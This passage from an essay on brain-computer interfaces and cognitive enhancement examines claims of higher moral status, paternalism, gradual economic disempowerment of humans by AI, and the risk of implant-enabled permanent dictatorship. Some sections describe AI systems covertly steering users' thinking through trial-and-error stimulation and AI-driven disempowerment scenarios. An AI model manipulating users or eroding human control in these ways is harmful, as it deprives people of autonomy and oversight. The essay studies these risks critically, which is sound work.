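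That would explain why no one can describe the higher status, but Agar admits that no one could describe it if it didn't exist either. He therefore also argues from known cases. Rocks have no moral status, sentient animals have some and persons have more. He infers that there is probably at least one higher level, because there are already three in the narrow range of minds that people know about and there is no upper limit to how good practical reasoning can get. He thinks this argument is stronger than the usual one for intelligent life on other planets, which extrapolates from the Earth alone.

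The inference from these levels to a higher one is still weak, because a scale can go on for ever without reaching another threshold. Numbers are negative, zero or positive, and no number is large enough to belong to a fourth category. The levels on Agar's list also differ in kind. Animals can feel, unlike rocks, and persons can answer for what they do, which animals mostly cannot. We can't tell from the number of levels whether there is another ability that would matter as much as these.

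The National Humanities Center's *Enhancing Moral Status?* (2011) also treats integrating technology with the body as a form of enhancement. This creates a further problem for claims of higher status, because the technology can fail or be removed. If status depended on an ability that came from an implant, a post-person could become an ordinary person again when the manufacturer went bankrupt and surgeons took the implant out. If the ability came from an AI model that served a million customers, it would be hard to say whether the higher status belonged to her or to the AI. One could argue that she would keep her status while disconnected, as people do while asleep. Unlike a sleeper, though, she would need a company to restore her ability, so an ability that someone rents seems a poor basis for a permanent moral rank.

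### Whether augmented people would believe it

Agar argues that beings with much better minds would judge moral status better than we do, and that we should defer to them if they are sincere. As an analogy, he says he accepts that 0.999 recurring equals 1 because better mathematicians tell him so, even though he still finds it absurd.

Those mathematicians have nothing to gain from the answer and can show a doubter the proof. Augmented people who claimed a higher status would be judging their own case, and by Agar's account they could not explain their reasons to anyone outside the group. Their sincerity would be weak evidence for the claim, since many slaveholders sincerely believed they were superior to the people they owned.

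Unaugmented people are biased too. McMahan thinks it "too congenial to be true" that the only important threshold of moral status falls just beneath us, with none above. He and Agar gain nothing by concluding that someone could outrank them, which makes their view slightly more credible. By the same reasoning, augmented people who denied having a higher status would deserve more trust than those who claimed it.

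Enhanced people would probably find it easy to believe that they had a higher moral status. David DeGrazia has argued that post-persons would have as much justification for ranking themselves above persons as persons have for ranking themselves above animals. Wilson (2012), in *Persons, post-persons and thresholds*, points out that this presupposes that Buchanan is wrong to think all persons are equal in status. A defender of equality can reply that unaugmented people, unlike cows, could ask those who ranked themselves higher to justify it and could find mistakes in the answer, however slowly. They could still do so if augmented people became a thousand times cleverer. This is also the best answer to Warwick's worry that augmented people might see everyone else as cows, though it might not persuade those who found such conversations unbearably tedious.

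How people treat animals gives some idea of how augmented people might treat everyone else if they believed their own moral status was higher. McMahan notes that Americans slaughter billions of animals a year for the difference in pleasure between meals with and without meat, which he considers trivial. If he is right, people who believe they have a higher status than animals treat them far worse than that status could justify. Augmented people might likewise treat a real but small difference in status as though it were enormous. But millions of vegetarians think that animals have a lower status and still refuse to eat them, so the belief does not determine how people act.

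### Whether creating them would be wrong

The 2002 treaty was meant to prevent cruelty. Agar thinks it would be wrong to create post-persons even though he assumes they would treat everybody exactly as morality requires.

Most people accept that it can be right to sacrifice a few people in a supreme emergency, such as Agar's example of nuclear plant workers sacrificed to stop a reactor from destroying a town. Agar worries more about "supreme opportunities", in which sacrificing someone would bring a great benefit. Researchers may not perform lethal experiments on people, however useful the results would be, but they do perform them on monkeys, whose kinship to us makes them good models of human disease. If post-persons developed from human beings, ordinary humans would be ideal subjects for research into post-persons' diseases. Agar also mentions Kurzweil's prediction that enhanced minds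 will eventually turn all matter and energy into material for thought, and notes that this could include people's brains and bodies.

The argument depends on why persons are protected from such experiments today. It might be because they can reason and hold others to account, which would still be true after post-persons arrived. Or it might be because no one has a higher moral status, which would stop being true. Agar prefers the second explanation because it also fits how people treat other living things. They feed carrots to rabbits and experiment on monkeys for human benefit, so beings seem to lose protection whenever others have a higher status.

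But the second explanation has an odd consequence. Suppose a woman is in hospital on Monday with a rare disease, and no doctor may cut her open to learn about it. On Tuesday, a laboratory on another continent produces the first post-person, who has the same disease. Nothing about the woman has changed, but a lethal experiment on her might now be permissible. It is much more plausible that something about her protected her on Monday. That explanation also fits carrots and monkeys, since neither can hold anyone to account.

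Agar's fear resembles one that Bostrom attributes to the political theorist Francis Fukuyama, that some existing people might lose moral status if new kinds of enhanced people appear. Bostrom answers that recognizing more people's status need not reduce anyone else's. Western societies extended full status to men without property, to women and to non-white people, and no one else lost theirs. This is a good answer if augmented people would join as equals, as those groups did, but it is less helpful against Agar, whose post-persons would have a higher moral status.

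Agar expects unaugmented people to receive little in return for what they lose. He observes that monkeys have suffered in research on Parkinson's disease, but no hospital would treat a monkey before its human patients. He concludes that we should avoid creating post-persons, whose needs would come before our own, because nobody has a duty to create them.

Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, is sympathetic to the idea that post-persons are possible but objects to this part of Agar's argument. People often mistreat monkeys, whereas Agar's post-persons never mistreat anybody. The right comparison is therefore with an imaginary world in which people treat animals only in justified ways, and animals there might be no worse off than in a world without people. The objection is strong because Agar's pessimism about compensation rests on how people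 actually treat animals.

Douglas also argues that other benefits might outweigh the harm even if the victims got nothing. He imagines a godlike observer who can add people to a world that contains only other animals. The animals would be worse off, but it is not obvious that the observer should leave people out, because many of them would have rich and fulfilling lives. Post-persons might have even better lives. Existing people who became post-persons would benefit too, provided that they survived the change. This last benefit is more relevant to implants than to inheritable genetic changes, since an adult could choose an implant for herself. Schneider's doubts about survival would matter a great deal in that case.

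The observer, however, is not one of the animals. People who chose to create post-persons would be imposing the consequences on their neighbours. The value of a new life does not usually justify such an imposition, just as wanting another child does not entitle a couple to seize their neighbours' house to make room.

Agar's scenario also shows a limit to alignment as a safeguard, because his post-persons might sacrifice unaugmented people even while giving their interests all the weight they deserved.

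### One boat and six people

Suppose a ferry sinks in cold water. The only boat that can help has time to reach either Ingrid, who has a powerful implant, or five people without implants who are clinging to a raft.

If all six have the same status and the pilot should save as many lives as he can, he should go to the raft. On Buchanan's view of status, Ingrid's ability gives her no special claim.

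McMahan's figures also favor saving the five. They concern killing rather than leaving someone to drown, but if the same ratios applied to rescue, a supra-person would count for between 1.05 and 2 ordinary people. Agar expects a much larger difference, like the gaps between rocks, animals and persons. Most people would save one person before five sheep, and if Ingrid stood that far above the others, the pilot should save her. So whom to rescue depends on the size of the difference as well as on whether a higher status is possible.

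Some philosophers reject ranks and hold that equal interests count equally, whoever has them. Even on this view, the people on the raft might not be saved. If Ingrid's implant would let her live another 300 years and each of the five on the raft could expect another 40, the five would have only 200 years to lose between them. A pilot who counted years would save Ingrid unless there were at least eight people on the raft. Equal status therefore does not guarantee equal treatment when some people have far more to lose. Many people would object that a rescuer should not add up life expectancies, and coastguards do not leave the elderly until last.

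The pilot might also save Ingrid because she is the only surgeon who can treat a hundred injured passengers on shore. That reason would apply to any such surgeon, with or without an implant, so it doesn't depend on her moral status.

Now suppose that everyone reaches land, and doctors can save Ingrid only by killing the other five for their organs. Buchanan's view rules this out. McMahan's figures do too, since they require saving hundreds of supra-persons to justify killing one ordinary person. Counting years would allow it, unless a separate rule forbade killing. On Agar's view it might be permissible, which is why he does not want anyone like Ingrid to exist.

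In practice, who drowns depends partly on what the pilot believes about Ingrid's status. If he wrongly thinks she outranks the others, he may save her and let five people die. If she does outrank them but he cannot tell, she may die instead. He might also believe she has a higher status and still go to the raft, because the law requires it or because his sister is on it.

### Wikler on ability and liberty

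The philosopher Daniel Wikler has argued that unaugmented people could lose important liberties even if they kept the same moral status as everyone else. A six-year-old, for example, has the same moral status as a judge but may not sign a lease.

*Future Incompetence* (Hanson, 2009) quotes Wikler, who observes that some people with mild intellectual disabilities manage well on certain farms but not in a city. Their minds are the same in both places, but the majority has arranged the city to suit itself. Because the city is dangerous for them, the state protects them by appointing someone to supervise them and taking away some of their rights. If enhanced people rearranged society to suit themselves, everyone else might become incompetent in the same way. Wikler concludes that the enhanced would then be within their rights to take away ours, presumably with humane intentions.

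Hanson calls this a great test for paternalists. Anyone who thinks superior understanding justifies running other people's lives should be willing to have their own life run by enhanced people. Wikler asks whether we object to such guardians on principle or only because we would be the ones under their care.

*Protecting civil Liberties in a cognitively enhanced future* (2023) defends a reply from classical liberalism, the tradition that limits what the state may do to individuals. It accepts that competent people may restrict the liberties of those who cannot manage their own affairs, but argues against restricting the liberties of people of normal ability in the same way. Competence would then have to mean being able to understand a decision and its consequences well enough, even if someone else understands them far better.

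Wikler argues that the decisions themselves could become harder. Suppose augmented people replace a two-page pension contract with one of 4,000 pages, which they can read in a second. Unaugmented people sign it without understanding it, and many lose their savings. The well-meaning augmented majority then passes a law that gives each unaugmented person a financial guardian. Unaugmented people now need the help, but only because of the new contract, and the majority could have kept the old one or required a plain summary. People who make others incompetent, when they could easily have avoided it, have a weak claim to take over their decisions.

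AI could also help people who haven't merged with it. A person who can't read 4,000 pages might be able to have an assistant on her phone explain them, just as people now rely on lawyers. If that worked, she would still be competent to choose a pension. Even if she couldn't manage her pension, that would be no reason to take away her vote.

Wikler's argument is strongest when augmented people are the majority, since a small minority could not easily redesign everyday life around itself. It holds even if the guardians are conscientious, fond of the people in their care, and excellent at looking after them. But if only augmented judges could follow the cases, an unaugmented person who wanted her rights back would have to ask the group that had taken them away, which would be domination in the sense used here even if the group meant well.

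One way to look for fair rules is to ask what people would agree to if they did not know which group they would belong to. John Rawls used this "veil of ignorance" to work out principles of justice. People behind the veil would surely insist on plain contracts and independent appeals, and would not allow lethal experiments on the unaugmented. In *The Relation Between Human Ethics and Cyborg Ethics*, Gerdes asks whether the veil would still work in a society of humans and cyborgs, whose bodies and vulnerabilities might no longer be alike. People would have to imagine living as someone in the other group, which neither side might be able to do. This is less of a problem with implants than with altered genes, because an adult who gets an implant has already lived without one.

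## How unaugmented people could lose income and influence without hostility

Augmented people could make everyone else's work unnecessary without claiming a higher moral status or wanting to rule anyone. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that AI could do this to all of humanity. According to the paper, economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them, and that dependence weakens as machines take over the work.

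### Institutions that cannot do without people

People influence institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting companies, and also just by doing work that nobody else can do. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence matters more, though it is easy to overlook because no one has ever seen a society without it.

In the United States, pay for labour has made up about 60 percent of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. Companies grow, ship and brew coffee because people who earn wages buy it. If AI did the work, companies would by default stop paying workers and would have less reason to make what workers want.

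Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. Even a dictator needs police officers who will obey, so he cannot do too much harm to the population they come from. Culture has had a similar limit, because an ideology that ruins its believers tends to die out with them. AI systems that wrote and spread ideas among themselves could keep such an ideology going.

Unaugmented people could lose income and influence without anyone planning it. A company that makes a person check every decision loses business to a rival that doesn't. The rival can then spend some of its profit on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades, so people who lose influence over the economy also lose it over politics and culture.

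Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a more extreme outcome. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable or even grow richer, but their share of wealth and decision-making shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford necessities because AI-driven businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

The best real-world comparison is with rentier states, which live off oil or similar income rather than their citizens' work. Saudi Arabia and Oman give their citizens free health care and many public jobs, so *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) is wrong to group them with Venezuela as rentier states where most citizens live in abject poverty. Kulveit and colleagues make the more careful claim that people who pay no taxes take less part in politics, and that the state can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. The Gulf states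 are therefore better evidence for a loss of influence than for a loss of income. Norwegians have kept both despite their country's oil, but Norway was a democracy long before it struck oil, and its citizens still work and pay high taxes.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of this kind and points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. A war, a financial crash or a ban could interrupt that progress, and a long interruption would give people time to respond.

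### When employers still want some people

*Gradual Disempowerment* is about people and AI. It does not discuss implants or a population in which only some people have them, so applying its argument to augmented people goes beyond its claims.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) comes closest to making the connection. It suggests that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI working alone. These teams might win because they are more efficient, even if their work reflects human values less well. An augmented person would be a very close-knit team of this kind.

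Many people might merge with AI because they fear becoming obsolete, the motive that Erler and Müller attribute to Musk and others. But each person who got an implant to keep her job would make it slightly harder for her colleagues to keep theirs without one.

A city's hospitals, tax office and police might come to hire only augmented staff because they make fewer mistakes. Those employees could still paralyse the city by striking, but a strike by everyone else would only close some cafés. Even a mayor who is fond of the café owners would have to keep the police happy first when money is short.

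Unaugmented people could start to lose income before implants worked well. Kulveit and colleagues expect people and firms to stop investing in skills they think AI will soon replace. Parents who expected employers to hire only augmented people might likewise stop paying for ordinary training. Employers would then find fewer capable applicants without implants, and might conclude that they had been right to prefer augmented applicants.

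Partial augmentation is less dangerous than replacement by AI in one respect. Augmented people would still eat, fall ill and want clean air, so an economy that served only them would still produce food and medicine, some of which others could buy. But it is more dangerous politically, because many of the people best placed to stop the unaugmented from being displaced would benefit from the process. Even generals and billionaires would have a reason to object if AI displaced everybody.

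### What 5 percent of people might produce

A simple model shows how unequal such an economy could become. Suppose 5 percent of people are augmented and each produces *m* times as much as an unaugmented person. Their share of total output is 0.05*m* / (0.05*m* + 0.95). The table applies this formula to a group of 100 people, counting one unaugmented person's output as one unit. It also gives the tax on augmented people's output that would double everyone else's income.

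| *m* | Output of the 5 augmented | Output of the other 95 | Augmented share | Tax needed to double the others' income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 95 | 34% | Impossible |
| 100 | 500 | 95 | 84% | 19% |
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 95 | 98% | 1.9% |

The augmented minority produces more than half of total output once *m* exceeds 19. The other 95 people produce the same amount in every row, so their shrinking share does not by itself make them poorer. But they could become poorer by competing for things in fixed supply, such as land. If land prices rose in line with total output, land would cost about 35 times as much in the last row as in the first, and the 95 would have no more money to spend on it.

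In the model, every unit of output is equally valuable, which is unrealistic. If augmented people produced a thousand times as many legal contracts, contracts would become very cheap. Everyone would benefit as a customer, and services that people wanted from an ordinary human, such as care for a small child, might become expensive by comparison.

It also does not address who owns the implants. A manufacturer that charged augmented workers most of their extra earnings for software updates could leave them little richer than their unaugmented neighbours. The money would go to the manufacturer's shareholders, who might include unaugmented people with pensions.

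Finally, the model leaves out AI that works without a human partner. If such AI added 50,000 units to the last row, the augmented share would drop from 98 percent to about 9 percent, and the 95 unaugmented people would produce less than 0.2 percent. Both groups would then be in the situation Kulveit and colleagues describe. This is a serious possibility because competition creates pressure to bypass the human part of a merged mind. If it happened, augmented people might become allies of the unaugmented majority instead of rivals.

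### How quickly the advantage spreads

Technology usually spreads, and an advantage that everyone can soon copy gives nobody lasting power. AI models are a current test of this, because some developers let anyone download theirs. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared the best downloadable models on December 3, 2026 with closed models that the public could use. A closed model had first matched the overall downloadable leader, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days earlier, and the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, 177 days earlier. Several major downloadable models since 2024 were about two to six months behind when they came out. The advantage therefore spreads quickly, but the leaders have kept renewing it.

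The advantage of a 93-day lead depends on how fast AI improves. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, calculates that the length of the tasks closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, the leading model would handle tasks about 1.5 times as long as a model 93 days behind. If productivity rose in the same proportion, which is only a rough guess, a 5 percent minority with the leading model would produce about 7 percent of output, which is far from domination.

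However, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the lag could grow to nine months, because the United States has tightened Chinese companies' access to chips and American laboratories are making it harder to train rival models on their models' output. On the same assumptions, a nine-month lag would mean about a threefold difference in capability. Faster progress would also widen the gap in capability, even if the lag stayed the same. If capability doubled every month, a three-month lag would mean an eightfold difference.

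People who are free to download a model may still be unable to run it. Mozilla's recommended set-up for Kimi K3, an earlier model in the series, uses at least 64 specialised chips. Most people will instead rent access, which is cheap at present but lasts only as long as the company chooses to sell it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI as saying that $20 a month now buys a model that surpasses the best human intelligence in some domains.

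The best models may not be for sale. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources and reported a widening gap between the power of AI and people's control over it. According to the summary of her report in Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, the unreleased models are far more capable than the public ones. One option under consideration would let outsiders use advanced systems only through particular business, scientific and mathematical applications. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* adds that insiders are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

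If the companies withheld models from the public for safety reasons, their employees could have a large advantage over everyone else, without implants and without having sought it. The lag between public models would then no longer measure the most important gap.

Implants would spread much more slowly than software. Anyone with enough storage can copy a model in hours, but each implant needs surgery. Augmenting 5 percent of humanity would take about 400 million operations. An interface that needed no surgery could spread faster if it worked well enough.

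### Who gains most from AI help

Even with equal access to AI, people might not benefit equally. In some trials, AI has helped weaker performers most. In *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?* (2026), Cruces, Fernandez Meijide and colleagues gave 1,174 adults a business problem, with or without an AI assistant. Everyone did better with the assistant, but people with less education gained far more, which closed about three quarters of the initial gap between them and the more educated. When participants then worked without AI, the more educated again did better. MIT Sloan describes an earlier study in which an AI assistant made call-centre agents 14 percent more productive, and the least skilled improved most.

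Other trials have found the opposite. In one reported by Columbia Business School, half of 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs could ask an AI business adviser questions over WhatsApp. After about two and a half months, access to the adviser had improved the performance of businesses that started out strong by more than 15 percent and lowered that of weak ones by nearly 10 percent.

Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial in Sierra Leone that found a milder version of the same pattern among 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes at 12 schools. In half the classes, chosen at random, teachers used Google's AI tutor in half of their lessons for eight weeks, with two students sharing each device. The tutor mostly asked guiding questions and gave direct solutions in about 2 percent of its messages. Scores in the classes with the tutor rose by 0.258 standard deviations relative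 to the others, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to the 60th.

The benefit was 0.195 standard deviations larger for each additional standard deviation of starting skill. If that relationship is linear, a student one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45 standard deviations, and a student one below gained about 0.06. The gap between them would then be 0.39 standard deviations wider than after ordinary lessons. Ghahramani (2026), in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, acknowledges the problem and says Google wants tools that help struggling students most.

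The most likely explanation for the conflicting results is that the trials involved different uses of AI. An assistant that can do most of a business exercise improves the results of anyone who hands the exercise over, while an AI tutor or adviser helps only people who can learn from it or tell good suggestions from bad. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026) supports this view. In its study, people taught themselves a technical subject, and how much they gained from AI depended on their skill at drawing out, filtering and checking its answers. People who lacked that skill gained little or did worse. Neither grades nor prior knowledge predicted who gained.

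An AI assistant that narrows gaps between workers in an experiment might still widen them at work. Lichtinger, in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, points out that such experiments give everyone the same task, whereas in a law firm a junior lawyer drafts memos and a partner advises clients. AI can do more of the junior's work than the partner's, so it may displace the junior rather than the partner.

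An implant that did the work for its user might therefore make augmented people more alike, and one that offered advice might favour already capable users. Neither result would help people without implants. Still, none of these trials found an advantage close to the tenfold one in the first row of the table. If 5 percent of people produced 14 percent more, their share of output would still be less than 6 percent.

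### Trade between unequal people

Economists have a more general reason to expect unaugmented people to find work. In 1817 David Ricardo explained why two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything, and the same reasoning applies to people.

Suppose an augmented person can write 100 reports or cook 10 meals in an hour, while an unaugmented person can write one report or cook one meal. To cook a meal, the augmented person gives up ten reports, while the unaugmented person gives up only one. If they trade four reports for each meal, she gives up four reports for her dinner instead of ten. He gets four reports for an hour of cooking, when he could have written only one himself.

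Comparative advantage protects unaugmented people better against a small augmented minority than against AI that works alone, because an augmented person's time is scarce. An AI that anyone can copy cheaply is not scarce in the same way. If a machine could do a day's cooking for ten cents' worth of electricity, no restaurant would need to pay a person more than ten cents for the same work.

It also doesn't guarantee a living wage. Horses could still pull carts after lorries arrived, but the work no longer paid for their feed. If augmented people bid up the price of land and energy, four reports might not be worth enough to cover the cook's rent.

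### Hanson's economy of copied minds

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Robin Hanson, the economist who regards AIs as our descendants, described a world in which ordinary people cannot earn a living. Engineers in this world make brain emulations of a few exceptionally productive people. Kulveit and colleagues summarise the result as an economy too fast for ordinary humans to compete in, where most of the population are short-lived copies of a few individuals.

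In Hanson's world, an employer who wants another excellent engineer can copy an emulation of one, so competition pushes emulations' wages down to roughly the cost of running them, and even the most productive minds are poor. Employers could not copy an engineer with implants, so in a partly augmented world she could keep charging a high price for her time and might become rich.

Hanson expects ordinary humans to retire and live on what they own. He thinks the economy might double every month or so, and people whose investments kept pace would soon be very rich. After a year of monthly doubling, $10,000 would become about $41 million. People with no investments, insurance or charity to rely on could starve.

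He expects emulations to respect human property for much the same reason that workers today do not rob pensioners. The same laws protect everyone's savings, and breaking those laws would endanger the workers' own savings. The argument is fairly good when owners and workers use the same courts and banks. But today's workers also expect to be pensioners one day, and an emulation could not expect to become an ordinary human.

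The economist Bryan Caplan disputes the forecast. He thinks people would choose the most docile minds to copy and in effect keep them as slaves, so humans would remain in charge. Other critics doubt that humans could keep their property. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which entered the industrial revolution with most of the advantages and still lost power to entrepreneurs. The aristocrats mostly stayed comfortable, however, so they too lost influence before income. Kulveit and colleagues also cite Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, who consider whether people displaced by AI might become too weak to defend their property rights.

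### Taxes and votes

People who own nothing would have to rely on redistribution, which the table suggests would become easier to afford as the gap grew. At *m* = 100, doubling everyone else's income would take a 19 percent tax on what augmented people produce, a lower rate than many people pay in income tax today. At *m* = 1,000, it would take less than 2 percent.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes that AI agents act through a kind of company owned by humans. It relies on this reply and on democracy. Governments could direct payments to people who lose their jobs to automation, and citizens could still elect representatives and regulate AI.

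Kulveit and colleagues argue that redistribution moves the problem from the economy to the state. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has to keep them productive and fairly content, but one that pays them an allowance can threaten to stop paying. They also expect elections to matter less if politicians depend on AI to draft and interpret laws. Giving people shares in the companies that make implants, instead of a monthly payment, would make them less dependent on whichever government is in power, though a hostile government could still confiscate the shares.

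Taxpayers can also leave. At *m* = 100, the five augmented people in the table would take 84 percent of the economy with them if they moved abroad. Unless governments agreed on a common minimum tax rate, they might compete to attract augmented people with low taxes.

Voting protects unaugmented people most while augmented people are few. At 5 percent of the electorate, augmented people could not outvote the rest, although they could lobby heavily. But if the technology spread, as optimists hope, unaugmented people would become the minority. With 60 percent of people augmented and *m* at 100, unaugmented people would produce less than 1 percent of output and cast 40 percent of the votes. A 0.7 percent tax on augmented people's output could double unaugmented people's incomes, but they could no longer pass it without augmented people's support.

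## Who controls the implant, and what neurotechnology law covers

Augmented people might work against everyone else without deciding to. If a government, a company or the AI in the device can change what they want, then in practice their power belongs to whoever controls the implant. MacKellar (2019), in *Cyborg Mind*, warns that a powerful system connected to the brain might give outsiders "direct and abusive access to the inner being of a person". Daniel, the procurement official whose implant nudged him towards its maker, gave that company one contract, but a dictator might use the same method on an entire police force.

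### The argument about permanent dictatorship

Rafferty (2020), in *A new x-risk factor*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that BCIs make lasting totalitarian rule more likely. The post counts such rule as an existential risk even if nobody dies, because humanity might never recover from it. The argument has three stages:

1. **Reading loyalty.** Secret police can watch what people do, but they can't tell who is only pretending to be loyal. A device that matched feelings to thoughts could reveal that an official feels disgust whenever he thinks of the leader.
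2. **Rewarding and punishing thoughts.** The state could answer a disloyal thought with pain or fear as soon as it occurred, and a loyal one with pleasure.
3. **Removing dissent.** Implants could stop people from feeling anger at the state at all. The police could also rewire captured rebels, who would then willingly lead them to their friends.

Dictatorships now fall through invasion, revolt, or the defection of officials who see that people live better elsewhere. Nuclear weapons already deter invasion, and Rafferty thinks implants would prevent revolt and defection. Dictatorships would then be permanent, while democracies could still become dictatorships, so free countries would disappear one by one.

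This conclusion depends heavily on the word "ever". Suppose a free country has a 10 percent chance of becoming a dictatorship in any century. If dictatorships never end, half of today's free countries will have fallen after about 660 years, and eventually all of them will. If a dictatorship has a 1 percent chance of ending in any century, about 9 percent of countries will be free in the long run. If democracies could also cut their own risk to 1 percent, half would be free. One commenter on the post suggested that they might do so by having soldiers swear to defend the constitution and inspectors use BCIs to check that the soldiers meant it.

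The victims in Rafferty's scenario are people with implants, but people without them would be in danger too. A ruler would need to implant only the police and army. If they made up 1 percent of a country of 50 million, that would take 500,000 implants. He would no longer have to worry that they might refuse an order. He could then dominate unaugmented people through augmented people who bore them no ill will and were no freer than the people they controlled.

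### How likely Rafferty thinks it is

The 2020 post estimates the chance of each step over the next hundred years, first cautiously and then less so.

| Step | Cautious | Less cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiently advanced BCIs come into wide use | 70% | 85% |
| Some country uses them to control its people | 30% | 70% |
| This kind of rule spreads across the world | 5% | 10% |
| It reaches everyone | 90% | 95% |
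| It lasts as long as humanity does | 90% | 95% |
| All five | 0.85% | 5.4% |

Rafferty compares these results with an estimate by the economist Bryan Caplan, who put the chance of a lasting world dictatorship at 5 percent over a thousand years, or about 0.5 percent a century. By that comparison, BCIs would nearly double the risk under the cautious figures and multiply it by about 11 under the others. But some of the dictatorships in Rafferty's total would presumably have arisen without implants. Subtracting Caplan's figure from the cautious one, both of which are guesses, leaves about 0.35 percentage points attributable to BCIs.

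Rafferty based the 70 percent on a 2011 survey that put the chance of human-level AI by 2100 at about 50 percent, and on the assumption that the necessary BCIs would be easier to build. A commenter who had looked into the subject at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute expected AI to come first, because experiments on living brains are difficult. AI has since advanced much faster than brain interfaces, which supports the commenter's view. A dictator with strong AI could use it to watch people and perhaps to replace disloyal police with machines, so implants would add less to the danger.

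The same commenter thought the 5 percent estimate for the spread of such rule was too low, because a large dictatorship could dominate the future by outgrowing other countries without conquering them. So the errors may partly cancel out.

The 90 percent chance of lasting indefinitely is the hardest figure to believe. To have a 90 percent chance of surviving just 10,000 years, a regime would need a chance of collapse of about 0.1 percent per century. Commenters pointed out that a dictator can die or have a change of heart, and that a nuclear war or a famine could destroy the system that keeps the implants running. One argued that revolts succeed only when part of the elite joins them. Rafferty had anticipated this and suggested that a ruler might also implant the elite, and even his own heirs. But somebody has to hold the controls, and that person can still change his mind. If the ruler hands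 the controls to an AI to prevent this, the regime's future depends on the AI's goals.

One commenter asked whether a state is really a dictatorship if everyone is loyal to it. Its rulers would still dominate their subjects, and rulers who can raise or lower people's loyalty have no reason to govern well.

### What present devices can write into a brain

Today's implants can produce simple sensations, ease a tremor and change a person's mood, but none can give its user a particular belief, or make her loyal to a party or hostile to people without implants.

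The senses are easier to reach because their wiring is similar in everyone. Nerve fibres from the inner ear are arranged by pitch, so engineers know roughly where to send a high note. A person's idea of the government depends on her own life, so it probably has a different pattern in every brain. The commenter from the Future of Humanity Institute doubted for this reason that machines will soon read complex thoughts, and the same difficulty applies to putting such thoughts into a brain. Another commenter suggested that people punished for a thought might learn to think it in a form the device doesn't detect.

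Someone might steer a person without knowing how her brain represents anything. The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Governing neuro-AI*, a September 2026 statement by the group that advises the European Commission on ethics, warns about AI systems that could shape thinking through continuous feedback. Such a system could make a small change in stimulation, observe what the user did next, and keep the changes that led her to do what its owner wanted. One trial an hour would be nearly 9,000 a year. The group acknowledges that many of the abilities it discusses are still unevenly developed. But trial and error needs much less science than Rafferty's thought police do, and a company could begin by making its customers feel slightly better whenever they used its service.

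### When the device changes the wish to keep it

A patient's wish to keep an implant is normally good evidence that it suits her, but it is much weaker evidence if the implant can change that wish. Ana might have refused her merger if she had known it would make her despise dementia patients. Now she would refuse to undo it, even if she could switch the device off by pressing a button.

But a change of wishes doesn't always invalidate consent. A severely depressed man might agree to brain stimulation only because his family begged him to, and be glad of it a year later. It would be absurd to remove the device because it had made him glad. Unlike Ana, he was treated in order to recover, and he would probably have welcomed the change if he had been able to believe in it beforehand. If the manufacturer had designed the device to make him fond of it, though, his gratitude would be little evidence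 that it was good for him.

Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, offers a mathematical model of authentic consent. It assumes that the processing that determines whether consent is valid has to happen in the person's own brain. A machine can help, but the brain must still handle whatever passes between the two. If Φ is the brain's capacity and *I* is the amount of consent-related processing a person can do, then

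*I* ≤ *g*(Φ, Φ),

where *g* increases with both the brain's own capacity and the flow of information to and from the machine, and that flow cannot exceed Φ. However powerful the machine becomes, the limit stays where it is. Kitamura argues that brain organoids, pieces of brain tissue grown from stem cells, could raise the limit because they would add to the brain itself, though large ones might threaten the person's identity.

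The result follows directly from the assumptions, and Kitamura has no measurements to test them. The model does describe one real danger, that a person may approve far more than she can understand. It is less helpful with Ana's problem, because a device could use a weak signal, well within the brain's capacity, to make its user want to keep it. Added living tissue might change her wishes just as much as a machine would.

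Ordinary consent forms already work badly for devices that only read the brain. Britain's data regulator had 20 members of the public discuss the subject, and Mondaq's *Neurodata On The Regulatory Radar* summarises the resulting report, published in July 2026. The participants found standard terms and conditions too complicated for informed consent, and wanted companies to ask permission first rather than make users opt out. They also thought brain data captures things people can't fully control. Someone who agrees to share her recordings today cannot know what software will be able to infer from them in five years.

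Devices that write to the brain need stronger safeguards. Before surgery, a patient could list the changes in herself that she would consider reasons to switch the device off, and name a relative to watch for them. Doctors could also turn the device off from time to time, wait for its effects to fade, and ask whether she wants it back on. Rita Leggett still missed her seizure-warning implant years after surgeons removed it, so the device was not making her want it back at that time.

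These checks have limits. Ana's relatives might be as captivated by her new success as she is. Switching off a device could also cause misery whether or not the device was good for the patient. After ten years, Ana's brain might have adapted so much that turning the device off would not bring back the person who first agreed to it.

### Chile's amendment and the Emotiv case

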